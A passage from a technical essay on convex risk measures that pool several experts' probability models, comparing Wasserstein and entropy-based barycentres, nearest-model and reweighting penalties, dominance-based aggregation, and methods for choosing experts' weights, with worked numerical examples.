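For the two experts with means of 80 and 120, G is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the constant is 2. With γ = 0.05, the risk is again 102.5.

### The distance determines the pooling rule

The manager's choice of distance is also a choice of how to combine the experts' opinions. Using W2 means averaging their quantiles, and using relative entropy means averaging the logarithms of their densities. Reversing the arguments of relative entropy gives a third rule, which is to average the probabilities themselves, because the average of KL(Pᵢ|Q) is smallest at the mixture Σ wᵢPᵢ. The three rules give different answers when the experts' models are normal and have equal weights.

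| Experts' means and standard deviations | Quantile average (W2) | Geometric mean (relative entropy) | Mixture (reversed relative entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ± 10 and 120 ± 10 | 100 ± 10 | 100 ± 10 | 100 ± 22.4 |
| 100 ± 10 and 100 ± 30 | 100 ± 20 | 100 ± 13.4 | 100 ± 22.4 |
| 80 ± 10 and 120 ± 30 | 100 ± 20 | 84 ± 13.4 | 100 ± 30 |

In the last row, the choice of distance changes the expected loss from 100 to 84 before any aversion to ambiguity is applied. The geometric mean weights each normal expert by the inverse of the stated variance, so the first expert gets nine times the weight of the second. This weighting is sensible if narrow distributions reflect better information, but dangerous if they reflect overconfidence.

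*Information from coincidences* (2026) describes the geometric mean as the only pooling rule that is consistent with Bayesian updating at all scales. Suppose two hydrologists put the chance of a flood at 10% and 50%, and both then see evidence that is three times as likely if a flood is coming. Geometric pooling gives 25% before the evidence and 50% after it, whether the manager pools or updates first. If the manager averages the probabilities instead, pooling first gives 56% and updating first gives 50%.

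Petracou and colleagues prefer W2. It is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, while relative entropy has neither property. W2 also limits the effect of using the wrong model, because if a utility function has a slope of at most K, the expected utilities under two models differ by at most K times the W2 distance between them.

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) finds a similar pairing for probabilities of finitely many events, where squared Euclidean distance corresponds to averaging the probabilities and relative entropy to taking their geometric mean. It suggests that one can use a preferred distance to argue for a pooling rule, or a preferred pooling rule to argue for a distance.

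For a risk measure, however, the distance must also work as a penalty away from the centre, and reversed relative entropy fails to do this. A candidate model can put 99% weight on the pooled model and 1% on an enormous loss. Its reversed relative entropy is at most −log 0.99, about 0.01, however large the loss. Under this penalty, any loss without an upper bound, such as a normally distributed one, would therefore require infinite capital for every γ.

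### Experts who exclude each other's outcomes

A geometric mean is zero wherever one of its factors is zero, so under relative entropy any expert with a positive weight can rule out an outcome. Suppose one expert says a loss is uniform between 0 and 100, and another says it is uniform between 90 and 190. Each gives the range from 90 to 100 a probability of 10%, but under the geometric barycentre the loss is certain to fall in that range. No value of γ can raise the capital above 100, although the second expert gives a 90% probability to a loss above 100. The W2 barycentre is uniform between 45 and 145, and with γ = 20 the risk is 105.

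If the second range started at 110, the two ranges would not overlap, and the average relative entropy would be infinite for every candidate. Subtracting its minimum would then mean subtracting infinity from infinity. Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos acknowledge this drawback and recommend the entropic version only when the experts' models are close to each other.

Vecer shows that similar models of continuously evolving prices can still have infinite relative entropy, because the price path reveals the volatility. If one expert sets the annual volatility of a share at 20% and another at 21%, each model gives probability zero to a set of paths that has probability one under the other, so the average relative entropy is infinite for every candidate. Vecer instead uses relative entropy to measure disagreement about average direction and a Wasserstein distance to measure disagreement about volatility.

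### How the loss responds to the risk factor

With one risk factor and W2, the quantile formula for a single reference model becomes

∫ [ Φ(g(s)) − (g(s) − g_B(s))²/(2γ) ] ds, with s running from 0 to 1.

If the loss has a constant slope b, so that Φ(z) = a + bz, the best upward shift at every level is γb instead of γ, so

ρ(X) = E_B[L] + γb²/2.

With the barycentre at 100 and γ = 20, a slope of 1 gives 100 + 10 = 110 and a slope of 2 gives 200 + 40 = 240. If the loss depends on several factors, with slopes a₁, …, a_d, the added term is γ/2 times the sum of the squared slopes.

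The slope matters because the models describe the factor, and the manager must use the same factor for every position. If the insurer who bears half the loss treated its half as a new factor and measured distances on that factor, it would get 50 + 10 = 60 instead of 52.5. The penalty on a model would then depend on the position, whereas in the representation of a convex risk measure it depends only on the model.

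For a smooth loss whose slope varies, moving the quantile by a small amount δ changes the integrand by about Φ′δ − δ²/(2γ). This is largest at δ = γΦ′, which gives the expansion of Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos:

ρ(X) = E_B[Φ(Z)] + (γ/2) E_B[Φ′(Z)²] + terms of order γ².

Nendel and Sgarabottolo (2022), in *A parametric approach to the estimation of convex risk functionals*, prove a first-order result around a single reference model. With the squared W2 penalty, the capital added to the expected loss, divided by γ, tends to half the mean squared slope of the loss as γ shrinks to zero. The loss may have kinks, as it does in many insurance contracts, provided its slope grows at most linearly. The reference model may be a list of past observations.

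If a contract pays the excess of Z over 100 and the barycentre is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the expected loss is 3.99 and the mean squared slope is 0.5. The expansion therefore gives a risk of 3.99 + γ/4. The exact risk is the expected excess of Z over 100 − γ/2, because shifting an outcome up by γ is worthwhile whenever the outcome is above that level.

| γ | First-order expansion | Exact risk |
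|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.99 | 5.07 |
| 20 | 8.99 | 10.83 |

The expansion works well for γ = 4 but misses about a sixth of the capital for γ = 20.

If the loss has a quadratic term, Φ(z) = a + bz + cz², the risk can be infinite. The integrand contains g² with the coefficient c − 1/(2γ). If this is positive, ever larger values of g increase the integrand without limit. The risk is therefore finite when 2cγ < 1, and infinite when 2cγ > 1. In the finite case, the best quantile function and the risk are

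g(s) = (g_B(s) + γb)/(1 − 2cγ),

ρ(X) = E_B[Φ(Z)] + γ E_B[Φ′(Z)²] / (2(1 − 2cγ)).

Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos mistakenly give the divisor of the quantile function as 1 − cγ in their one-factor example. It should be 1 − 2cγ, which follows from their condition for a maximum. Their example with several factors, where a matrix A replaces c, correctly has I − 2γA.

With Φ(z) = z²/100, the normal barycentre above and γ = 20, the expected loss is 101 and the risk is 168.3. The quantile function with the printed divisor, which omits the 2, gives a risk of 142.0. Under the printed formula, the risk would also stay finite up to γ = 100, but it is infinite from γ = 50 onwards.

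### Ambiguity aversion that looks like risk aversion

Petracou and colleagues apply the same construction to utility. Their Fréchet multiplier preferences value an uncertain payoff X by

U(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[u(X)] + (θ/2)(F(Q) − V) },

where θ corresponds to 1/γ. They are variational preferences, with a penalty that comes from the experts' models. The paper also defines a broader family in which the penalty is an increasing convex function of F(Q), without subtracting V.

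With W2, the worst-case quantile z at each level satisfies z = x − u′(z)/θ, where x is the barycentre's quantile. The person therefore evaluates X as if every quantile were lower than the barycentre suggests, and lowers it most where an extra unit of money matters most. For large θ this gives

U(X) = E_B[ u(X) − u′(X)²/(2θ) + u′(X)²u″(X)/(2θ²) ] + terms of order 1/θ³.

The expression in brackets depends only on the payoff, so the formula resembles expected utility under the barycentre with a different utility function. For logarithmic utility, its first two terms are ln x − 1/(2θx²). The second term is 1/θ times the utility function −1/(2x²), which has a relative risk aversion of 3, compared with 1 for ln x. An ambiguity-averse person with logarithmic utility therefore acts like someone who trusts the barycentre but is more averse to risk. With θ = 100, these two terms imply a relative risk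 aversion of about 1.08 at a wealth of 0.5, 1.02 at a wealth of 1 and 1.005 at a wealth of 2, so the effect fades as wealth rises.

For exponential utility (1 − e^(−λx))/λ, the first correction is −e^(−2λx)/(2θ), which has twice the absolute risk aversion of the original utility. The paper prints an extra factor of λ in this term.

The resemblance to expected utility is in fact exact. Since the minimisation takes place separately at each level, U(X) equals the expectation under B of

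v(x) = min over z of { u(z) + (θ/2)(z − x)² }.

An observer therefore cannot distinguish doubt about the experts' models from extra risk aversion by looking at choices between payoffs that depend only on X. The same problem arises when the penalty is relative entropy around a single model.

Logarithmic utility also needs a restriction. The penalty for moving the whole distribution to a payoff near zero is bounded, but the logarithm falls without limit, so the minimum over all models is minus infinity. Petracou and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the experts rule out payoffs near zero, considering only models that do the same, and requiring θ to be large enough. In the example with θ = 100 and a wealth of 1, the restriction is harmless, because the lowest allowed payoff would have to be below 10⁻²¹ to affect the result.

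They use these preferences to set the social discount rate, the rate at which governments discount future costs and benefits. This rate falls when the expected marginal utility of future consumption rises. Ambiguity aversion lowers every quantile of consumption, which raises expected marginal utility and so always lowers the rate. In the paper's numerical examples, the reduction is largest over short horizons.

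That pattern arises partly because θ is the same at every date. With logarithmic utility and θ = 100, even if all the experts agree that consumption will grow from 1 by exactly 2% a year, the rate falls by about 1 percentage point for a horizon of one year and by 0.003 points for fifty years. Under the penalty, next year's consumption can differ from the barycentre as easily as consumption in fifty years can, and the formula spreads the effect over fewer years when the horizon is short. A regulator who is more confident about next year than about the distant future would need a θ that falls with the horizon.

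### Whether a large parameter means aversion

Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos call γ an uncertainty aversion parameter, which fits their proof that risk rises with γ. But they explain the name differently right after defining the W2 version. They observe that a small γ penalises dispersion more and keeps the worst-case model close to the barycentre, and they describe an uncertainty-averse person as someone who wants a single model and is "hostile to the existence of many and possibly conflicting models". On this description, a small γ would mean high aversion.

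Petracou and colleagues introduce θ as a parameter "quantifying uncertainty aversion", but a larger θ means less aversion because θ multiplies the penalty. As θ grows, the preferences in their model approach expected utility under the barycentre, which involves no aversion to ambiguity.

Under Ghirardato and Marinacci's comparative definition, the person more averse to ambiguity has the lower penalty, which means a larger γ or a smaller θ. A manager who insists on the barycentre because they dislike conflicting models has a small γ, so by this definition they are nearly neutral towards ambiguity. In a footnote, Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos also interpret γ as the manager's confidence in the experts' information. But a manager with more confidence in the pooled model would choose a smaller γ, so γ would measure lack of confidence.

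## Whether disagreement between experts raises the measured risk

A manager whose two experts put the mean loss at 80 and 120 knows much less than one whose experts both say 100. Yet the Fréchet risk measure with W2 and γ = 20 gives 110 in both cases. The risk of some position can rise only if the minimal penalty on some model falls, and here the disagreement leaves the penalty on every model unchanged.

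### What the subtraction removes

For a single risk factor, the penalty that remains after subtracting the Fréchet variance V depends on the experts only through their barycentre B.

This conflicts with how the measure's inventors describe it. Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos write that γ controls how heavily the measure penalises the variance of the experts' models, but their one-factor formula for the risk does not contain that variance. Petracou and colleagues describe a regulator with "an aversion towards model dispersion", but the regulator's discount rate would be the same if every expert had proposed the barycentre. In one of their numerical experiments, they specify the barycentre directly and need no individual models.

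When losses are not linear in the factor, the measured risk can be lower than the loss both experts expect, which is worse than being unaffected by their disagreement. Suppose a position loses (Z − 100)²/10, so that a move away from 100 in either direction increases the loss. The experts, whose means are 80 and 120, both expect a loss of 50. Under the barycentre, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the expected loss is only 10. With γ = 1 the capital is 12.5, a quarter of the loss that both experts expect.

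Leaving V in the penalty makes matters worse. The risk of the original loss is then

sup over Q of { E_Q[L] − F(Q)/(2γ) } = 110 − V/(2γ).

The risk falls to 100 for the pair who disagree, where V is 400, and stays at 110 for the pair who agree, where V is zero. The same disagreement would give an empty position a risk of −10, so a firm that owned nothing could withdraw 10 in cash.

The broader family of preferences in Petracou and colleagues' paper has the same defect. The penalty is an increasing convex function of F(Q), so a larger V raises the penalty on every model. For example, the penalty F(Q)²/32,000 gives a risk of 115 when the experts agree and 102.9 when they disagree. Subtracting the barycentre's own penalty raises the second figure only to 107.9. It stays below 115 because, with a convex function, a candidate's extra distance from the barycentre adds more to the penalty when the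 experts already disagree.

Disagreement can also lower the measured risk in the constraint form. The coherent measure of Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos limits F(Q) without subtracting V. Suppose the limit is 500. If the experts agree, the mean can rise by √500, or about 22.4, and the risk is 122.4. If they disagree, V accounts for 400 of the 500, so the mean can rise by only 10 and the risk is 110. If they disagree and the limit is below 400, no model satisfies the constraint.

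Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos note that a Lagrange multiplier turns this constraint into a penalty. But the multiplier depends on how much the experts disagree. The matching γ is 22.4 for the experts who agree and 10 for those who disagree.

### Betting inside the firm

The perverse effect comes from adding the experts' penalties together. In convex duality, adding penalties corresponds to an operation on the risk measures called inf-convolution. *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives Via Minimization of Risk Measures* (2007) defines it for two measures as the least total risk that one can reach by splitting a position between them:

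inf over H of { ρ_A(X − H) + ρ_B(H) }.

For any split of X and any model Q, the risk of the first part is at least its expected loss under Q minus α_A(Q), and the risk of the second part is at least its expected loss under Q minus α_B(Q). The total risk is therefore at least E_Q[−X] − α_A(Q) − α_B(Q). Under mild conditions, by duality, the best split attains the largest of these lower bounds.

Before subtraction, the Fréchet penalty is such a sum. A firm might have two divisions, each using one expert's model and half of the W2 penalty. With γ = 20, a division whose expert puts the mean at m needs capital of bm + 20b² to carry a share b of the loss.

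| Experts' means | Share of the first division | Share of the second division | Total capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50% | 50% | 110 |
| 80 and 120 | 50% | 50% | 110 |
| 80 and 120 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 60 and 140 | 150% | −50% | 70 |

When the experts agree, equal shares of the loss are best. When they estimate mean losses of 80 and 120, the firm needs less capital if the more optimistic division carries the whole loss. When the estimates are 60 and 140, the best arrangement includes a bet between the divisions, in which the optimistic division takes on more than the entire loss and the other profits when the loss is high. Each division considers its side of the bet favourable.

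The divisions can do this even when there is no loss to share. With means of 80 and 120, they can bet on whether Z will be above or below 100, and their combined capital falls to −10. This apparent profit equals V/(2γ). For a single factor and the W2 distance, it is the same whatever position the firm holds, so subtracting V removes it exactly, and the result no longer depends on the disagreement.

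In an extreme case from the 2007 paper, agent A is neutral to risk and trusts a single model Q_A. The least total risk is then the expected loss under Q_A minus the penalty that B puts on Q_A, so the total falls as B finds A's model less plausible.

Such gains are reasonable for separate agents, because each bears the consequences of their own beliefs. *Risk sharing under heterogeneous beliefs without convexity* (2021) studies how agents with different reference probabilities can best divide a loss. A single firm has no counterparty for its internal bets and pays the whole loss whichever expert is right, so its capital should not fall just because its divisions are willing to bet against each other.

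### Several risk factors

With more than one factor, F(Q) is at most W2(Q, B)² + V and can be smaller. We can move probability from Q to an expert's model by following the best plan from Q to B and then the best plan from B to the expert. Averaged over the experts, the squared distances of these combined moves equal W2(Q, B)² + V. The combined moves are optimal with one factor, but with several a more direct move may be shorter. After subtracting V, the penalty is therefore never larger than if all the experts proposed B, and it may be smaller, so disagreement can raise the capital.

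The two experts in the earlier example agree on the means of two uncorrelated normal factors, but one gives them standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the other gives 1 and 10. If the loss is the product of the two factors' deviations from their means, and γ = 0.2, the risk is 16.9. If both experts had given standard deviations of 5.5 for both factors, the barycentre would be the same but the risk would be 6.3.

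Disagreement between experts raises the measured risk only in some cases. Disagreement about the means does not raise it, and when losses are linear in the factors, disagreement has no effect at all. A manager who wants capital to reflect disagreement cannot rely on the number of factors to achieve this.

### Staying close to one expert

A different penalty measures the distance from a candidate model to the nearest expert instead of the average distance to all of them:

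α(Q) = min over i of αᵢ(Q),

where αᵢ is the penalty centred on expert i. The resulting risk is the largest of the experts' separate risks:

ρ(X) = max over i of ρᵢ(X).

Föllmer and Knispel call such measures robustified. With relative entropy and γ = 0.05, the first expert's model gives 82.5 and the second's gives 122.5, so the robustified risk is the larger figure, 122.5. If both experts had put the mean at 100, it would be 102.5. With W2 and γ = 20, the robustified risk is 130 when the experts disagree and would be 110 if both put the mean at 100.

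Föllmer and Knispel show that, as γ falls to zero, the robustified entropic measure approaches the largest expected loss under any of the models. In the example, this limit is 120, whereas the measure centred on the geometric mean approaches 100. So the manager can fully trust the details of every model and still need capital because she doesn't know which model is right.

Pooling contracts averages out independent fluctuations but does not remove this part of the capital, because an error in the mean affects every contract. Föllmer and Knispel consider a portfolio of contracts that are independent and identically distributed under each model. Under the constraint form of the robustified measure, the capital per contract approaches the largest expected loss under any of the models as the number of contracts grows. If each contract has the loss distribution in the example and the entropy limit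 is 0.125, the capital per contract falls from 125 for one contract to 120.5 for a hundred.

The drawback is that an expert's credibility no longer affects the measured risk. Suppose a third expert, to whom the manager gives a weight of 1%, puts the mean at 200. The robustified entropic risk jumps to 202.5, as it would if the manager trusted that expert completely. *Robust risk measures* argues more generally that worst-case measures are often too conservative because they disregard intermediate or more plausible models, although its own alternative averages over nearby payoffs, not over experts.

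### Not knowing which model is right, and fearing that none is

Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give the nearest-model penalty a foundation in choice. Their decision maker has a set M of "structured" models, such as climate models with scientific reasoning behind them, but suspects that all of them are wrong. To guard against this, the person also considers "unstructured" models, which have no scientific motivation and serve only to represent possible errors. The criterion is

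V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in M of c(p, q) },

where c(p, q) measures how far the unstructured model p is from the structured model q. This is the robustified risk measure with its sign reversed.

The argument uses two preferences. A mental preference ranks one act above another only if every structured model supports that ranking, after allowing for errors in the model, so it may leave two acts unranked when the models conflict. A behavioural preference must rank every pair of acts, because the person has to choose.

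Two axioms connect the mental preference to the person's choices. Consistency requires the person to follow the mental preference whenever it gives a ranking. Caution requires the person to choose a sure outcome over an uncertain act unless the mental preference ranks the act at least as high.

For the experts who say 80 and 120, with relative entropy and γ = 0.05, the uncertain loss is as bad as a sure loss of 82.5 under the first expert's model and 122.5 under the second's. If someone offers to replace it with a sure loss of 130, the exchange is worse under both models, so by consistency the person keeps the uncertain loss. If the sure loss is 110, the exchange is worse under the first model but better under the second, so by caution the person accepts the exchange. The same happens at every sure loss between 82.5 and 122.5. The person therefore treats the uncertain loss as equivalent to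 a sure loss of 122.5.

The paper separates two attitudes that a single penalty usually combines, aversion to ambiguity about which structured model is right and fear of misspecification, meaning that none of them is right. Someone with no fear of misspecification puts an infinite penalty on every model outside the structured set and uses maxmin expected utility, which gives 120 in the example. Fear of misspecification adds the other 2.5. With only one structured model there is no ambiguity among models, and the criterion reduces to Hansen and Sargent's multiplier form when c is a multiple of relative entropy.

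This separation depends on the weak form of certainty independence. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that if the mental preference satisfied the stronger form, the person would have to use maxmin over the structured models, as if they did not fear misspecification.

Their main theorem also contains an axiom that excludes the W2 distance. The axiom requires the mental preference to be indifferent between two acts if they are equal with probability one under every structured model. Any model that gives positive probability to an event with zero probability under the nearest structured model must therefore receive an infinite penalty. A manager who worries about outcomes that every expert has overlooked should reject this axiom. According to the paper, without the axiom c only has to be a statistical distance, which need not exclude such models.

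The caution axiom is the more contentious assumption, because it makes the person always rely on the most pessimistic model when models conflict. Under this criterion, two people with the same utility function and the same set of models can differ only in how much they fear misspecification, since the axiom already makes both of them as averse as possible to ambiguity among the models.

### Mixing and reweighting the experts

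Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues therefore also study what happens without caution. In terms of capital, their entropic version is

ρ(X) = (1/δ) log Σ wᵢ exp(δρᵢ(X)),

where ρᵢ is the entropic risk under expert i's model with parameter γ, and δ is a separate parameter for doubt about the experts' weights. An equivalent formula makes the role of δ clearer:

ρ(X) = sup over v of { Σ vᵢρᵢ(X) − KL(v|w)/δ }.

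The manager looks for the worst way to reweight the experts and deducts a penalty for moving away from the original weights w. The parameter γ controls doubt about each expert's model, and δ controls doubt about how credible each expert is.

As δ falls to zero, the risk approaches the weighted average of the experts' separate risks, which is 102.5 for the pair who say 80 and 120. The risk is 104.5 at δ = 0.01 and 115.8 at δ = 0.1, and it approaches the nearest-model figure of 122.5 as δ grows. By choosing δ, the manager can set the response anywhere between ignoring the disagreement about the mean and letting the most pessimistic expert determine the risk.

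When δ equals γ, the two logarithms combine, and the formula becomes the ordinary entropic risk under the linear mixture Σ wᵢPᵢ. For γ = 0.05 this gives 111.2. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues attribute the corresponding preferences to a 2020 suggestion by Chamberlain. These preferences are convenient because the manager needs only one reference model and one parameter, but they bring back the problem of telling doubt about a model from extra risk aversion.

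If γ falls to zero instead, each ρᵢ becomes the expected loss under that expert's model, and the formula becomes the smooth ambiguity model with an exponential function. With δ = 0.05, the capital is 108.7 when the experts say 80 and 120, and 100 when they agree on 100. Any capital above the average expected loss is then due to disagreement. Only weighted averages of the experts' models have a finite penalty, so this version gives no protection if all the experts are wrong in the same direction.

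The table compares these constructions for a linear loss, with equal weights and with both parameters set to 0.05 where they apply. The last column gives the way of viewing the experts that makes each construction most natural.

| Construction | Both 100 ± 10 | 80 ± 10 and 120 ± 10 | 100 ± 10 and 100 ± 30 | View of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk under the geometric mean | 102.5 | 102.5 | 104.5 | Their information is complementary, and a narrow distribution reflects knowledge |
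| Average of the experts' risks | 102.5 | 102.5 | 112.5 | Errors in their separate capital figures tend to cancel |
| Entropic risk under the linear mixture | 102.5 | 111.2 | 114.9 | One of them is roughly right, with a probability close to the weight |
| Nearest model | 102.5 | 122.5 | 122.5 | One of them is roughly right, and the weights are no guide to which |
| Smooth model, γ near zero | 100 | 108.7 | 100 | One of them is exactly right, but the weights may be wrong |

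Averaging the experts' risks gives the same figure as taking the geometric mean of their distributions when the experts disagree about the mean, but not when they disagree about the spread. The geometric mean almost eliminates the extra risk implied by the wider distribution, while averaging the risks keeps half of it.

Averaging the experts' risks also avoids the failure in the example where both experts expected a loss of 50. Each expert's risk is at least that expert's expected loss, so the average is at least 50. The linear mixture and the nearest-model penalty also give a risk of at least 50. But for a linear loss, overestimates and underestimates of the mean cancel in the average, so disagreement about the mean has no effect.

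The constructions also respond differently to the expert with a weight of 1% and a mean of 200. Including that expert raises the average from 102.5 to 103.5 and the risk under the linear mixture from 111.2 to about 125. Under the nearest-model penalty, the risk is 202.5. The mixture responds strongly because the entropic measure weights outcomes exponentially, so a manager who uses the mixture still has to choose the experts carefully.

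Replacing the barycentre with the linear mixture would not raise the measured risk under the W2 penalty. The mixture has the same mean of 100 and differs only in its spread, which does not affect the risk under this penalty when the loss is linear, so with γ = 20 the risk is again 110. Disagreement raises the measured risk only if the centre preserves it and the penalty is sensitive to it.

If the manager suspects that every model is wrong, a weight cannot be the probability that an expert's model is true. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues instead interpret it as the probability that the model is the closest in the set to the truth. This interpretation suits the linear mixture and the reweighting penalty, but it is irrelevant to the nearest-model penalty, which ignores the weights.

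### Combining the distributions first

Another approach builds a single cautious distribution from the experts' models before choosing any risk measure. Mao, Wang and Wu (2022), in *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization*, look for the least risky distribution that is at least as risky as every expert's model. The result depends on the definition of "at least as risky".

Under first-order stochastic dominance, one loss distribution is at least as risky as another if each of its quantiles is at least as high. With this order, the combined model takes the highest of the experts' quantiles at every level, whereas the W2 barycentre takes their average. For the experts who say 80 and 120, the combined model is the second expert's, and its entropic risk is 122.5.

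For the experts who agree on a mean of 100 but disagree about the standard deviation, the combined model follows the narrow distribution below the median and the wide one above it. Its mean is 108 and its entropic risk is 123.4. This risk is higher than under either expert's model because the combined model takes the worse half of each distribution.

Second-order dominance is a weaker condition. It compares the average loss over the worst fraction of outcomes, for every fraction. Under this order, the wide distribution by itself is at least as risky as the narrow one, and the combined model gives 122.5. Mao and colleagues prove that, for any risk measure consistent with both orders, the largest of the experts' risks is at most the risk under the second-order model, which is at most the risk under the first-order model.

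The second-order model can also be more cautious than every expert. Suppose one expert says the loss is exactly 6, and another says it is 10 with probability 25% and zero otherwise. The average loss over the worst half of outcomes is 6 for the first expert and 5 for the second. Under the combined model it is 7.3. A mixture with a weight of two thirds on the second expert gives the same figure, the highest that any mixture of the two models can reach. The extra capital is reasonable if the manager thinks either expert might be right, since the worst half of outcomes then includes some from each model.

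Mao and colleagues use this link to mixtures to characterise the two most common risk measures. They require the risk under the combined model to equal the largest risk over the original set, for every convex set of models with an upper bound. Among measures that are cash-invariant, positively homogeneous and suitably continuous, only Value at Risk meets this requirement for first-order dominance, and only Average Value at Risk meets it for second-order dominance.

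A manager can use the combined model for simulations or with several risk measures, which is an advantage over a single capital figure. But the method treats careless and careful experts alike. In slides with the same title, Wang (2022) lists unequal treatment of the models as future work.

### Making γ depend on the disagreement

A manager who wants to keep the W2 barycentre can instead raise γ when the experts disagree. Since √V and the γ of the W2 penalty are both in units of money, the simplest rule is γ = √V. For a linear loss with slope 1, this gives a risk of 110 when the experts say 80 and 120, and 100 when both say 100. The risk measure is still convex, because V depends on the experts' models and not on the position.

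The comparison of the barycentre to a least-squares estimate supports a rule of this kind, because a statistician who fits a line through widely scattered points reports a wide margin of error rather than subtracting the scatter and ignoring it. If n equally credible experts make independent errors, the standard error of their average is √(V/(n − 1)). This is 20 for two experts who say 80 and 120, and 6.7 for ten experts, five at each value. Setting γ equal to the standard error lets the worst-case mean rise by one standard error, so the capital is 110 with two experts and 103.3 with ten.

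Independence is a strong assumption, because experts who rely on the same data or textbook may agree and all be wrong. V is then small, and the rule gives too little capital. A fixed minimum for γ reduces this danger. With γ = 10 + √V, for example, the risk is 105 when the experts agree and 115 when they say 80 and 120.

Applying a concave function such as the square root to F(Q) can also make disagreement raise the risk, without an explicit rule for γ. A convex function had the opposite effect. With the penalty 1.25(√F(Q) − √V), the measured risk is 110 for the experts who say 80 and 120, and 100 for those who agree. Near the barycentre, this penalty behaves like the original with γ = √V/1.25. Farther away, it grows only in proportion to the distance, so any linear loss with a slope above 1.25 would need infinite capital.

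All these adjustments share a weakness when there are several factors, because V measures the experts' disagreement about all the factors together. Suppose the experts agree on the distribution of a river's height, with a mean of 100, but put the mean of a currency index at 80 and 120. With γ = √V, a flood policy whose loss equals the river's height needs capital of 110, although its loss does not depend on the currency. If the experts also agreed about the currency, the policy would need 100.

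The smooth model and the nearest-model penalty do not have this problem, because they compare the experts' assessments of the position itself. For small δ, the smooth model adds approximately δ/2 times the variance of the experts' expected losses. This variance is zero for the flood policy and 400 for a position whose loss equals the currency index.

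## Choosing the weights and the aversion parameter

The axioms determine neither the experts' weights nor γ, and both can change the capital a great deal. For example, under the W2 penalty with γ = 20, if two experts put the mean loss at 80 and 120, moving ten percentage points of weight from the first to the second raises the capital by 4. Raising γ from 20 to 28 has the same effect.

### Equal weights

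In *A Framework for Treating Model Uncertainty in the Asset Liability Management Problem*, Papayiannis (2023) links equal weights to a manager who knows nothing about the experts' credibility. If the models describe different scenarios instead of rival opinions, the weights can represent the probabilities of those scenarios.

Equal weights work well when the experts make independent errors. Papayiannis tested this on a simulated company that invests in a bond and two shares to cover its future liabilities. Each expert's model was the true model with random noise added to its parameters, and the company used the equally weighted W2 barycentre of these models without extra caution. In the noisiest setting, a company that relied on one expert put an average of 147% of its wealth into the bond, which it financed by selling shares short. Under the true model, it would have put in 76%. With 30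 experts, the average was also 76%.

In 95% of runs, the estimated variance of the company's surplus was within about 25% of the true value with one expert and within about 5% with 30. When experts' errors are independent, the error in their average shrinks with the square root of the number of experts, and 25% divided by √30 is 4.6%. The experiment did not include experts who share an error, which averaging would not remove.

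### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

A manager who doubts that the experts are equally good can test them. The standard procedure is Cooke's classical model, which researchers have used to forecast sea-level rise and to study foodborne disease. De Nooy (2025) sets out the steps in a bachelor's thesis, *Cooke's Classical Model*.

1. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for several calibration questions. The researcher knows the answers and the experts do not.
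2. If an expert's probabilities are right, about 5% of the answers fall below the lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest quantile. Let p be these expected shares and s the actual shares over M questions. The statistic 2M·KL(s|p) then has approximately a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability of a value at least as large as the observed one.
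3. The information score is the relative entropy of the expert's distribution with respect to a uniform distribution over the plausible range, averaged over the questions. Narrow distributions score higher.
4. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cut-off.

Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and one true answer falls below the expert's lowest quantile, four fall in each middle interval and one falls above the highest quantile. The expert's calibration score is 0.83. An overconfident expert with counts of 3, 2, 3 and 2 scores only 0.014. Halving the width of the intervals adds only about 0.6 to the information score, which is too little to offset the low calibration score. If the information scores are 1 for the first expert and 1.6 for the second, the weights are 97% and 3%. If the first expert puts the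 mean loss at 80 and the second at 120, switching from equal weights to these moves the barycentre from 100 to 81 and the W2 capital from 110 to 91.

This test is especially useful for pooling with relative entropy, which favours experts with narrow distributions, because it can show whether those experts are well informed or overconfident.

With few questions, however, the scores are crude. De Nooy compares two experts who give almost identical answers to ten questions. One has four medians that match the true values exactly, yet scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. The method counts an exact match as falling in the lower middle interval, so this expert appears to have too many answers there. De Nooy therefore advises against reading much into a difference between two scores unless one is below 0.05 and the other above it.

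De Nooy also removed individual experts and questions from 49 past studies to see how much the pooled model's calibration changed. The results were more stable in studies with more experts. More questions helped some versions of the method, but there was no clear trend for others.

Cooke's method pools the experts by mixing their probabilities. Disagreement between the experts widens a mixture but not a quantile average, so two experts may each be well calibrated and still have a W2 barycentre that is too narrow. A manager who combines Cooke's weights with a W2 barycentre should therefore also score the barycentre on the questions used to score the experts.

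### Fitting the weights to data

If there are observations of the risk itself, the manager can choose the weights that bring the barycentre closest to them. Androulakis, Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos (2026), in *Barycentric model aggregation in the Wasserstein space of distributions*, study this method for a single risk factor. Let gᵢ be the experts' quantile functions and g₀ the quantile function of n observations. The fitted weights minimise

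½ ∫ ( Σ wᵢgᵢ(s) − g₀(s) )² ds, with s running from 0 to 1,

over all non-negative weights that sum to one. For the experts who say 80 ± 10 and 120 ± 10, data with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 10 give weights of 25% and 75%. If the data have a mean of 130, the second expert gets all the weight and the barycentre is still 10 too low.

Androulakis and colleagues prove that the fitted barycentre converges, as the sample size n grows, to the barycentre closest to the true distribution. The objective is quadratic in the weights. Its coefficients are integrals of products of quantile functions, and these integrals converge as n grows. The set of possible weights is closed and bounded, so the objective converges uniformly over it, and its minimisers approach those of the limiting problem. The closest barycentre may still be far from the true distribution, depending on the experts.

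The weights may not be unique even though the barycentre is. Suppose three experts with the same standard deviation put the mean at 80, 100 and 120, and the data are centred on 100. Putting all the weight on the middle expert fits perfectly, but so does putting half on each of the other two. The Fréchet variance V is zero in the first case and 400 in the second. A manager who sets γ = √V would hold capital of 100 or 110 depending on which solution the computer found. Weights fitted to locate the centre are therefore unsuitable for measuring disagreement.

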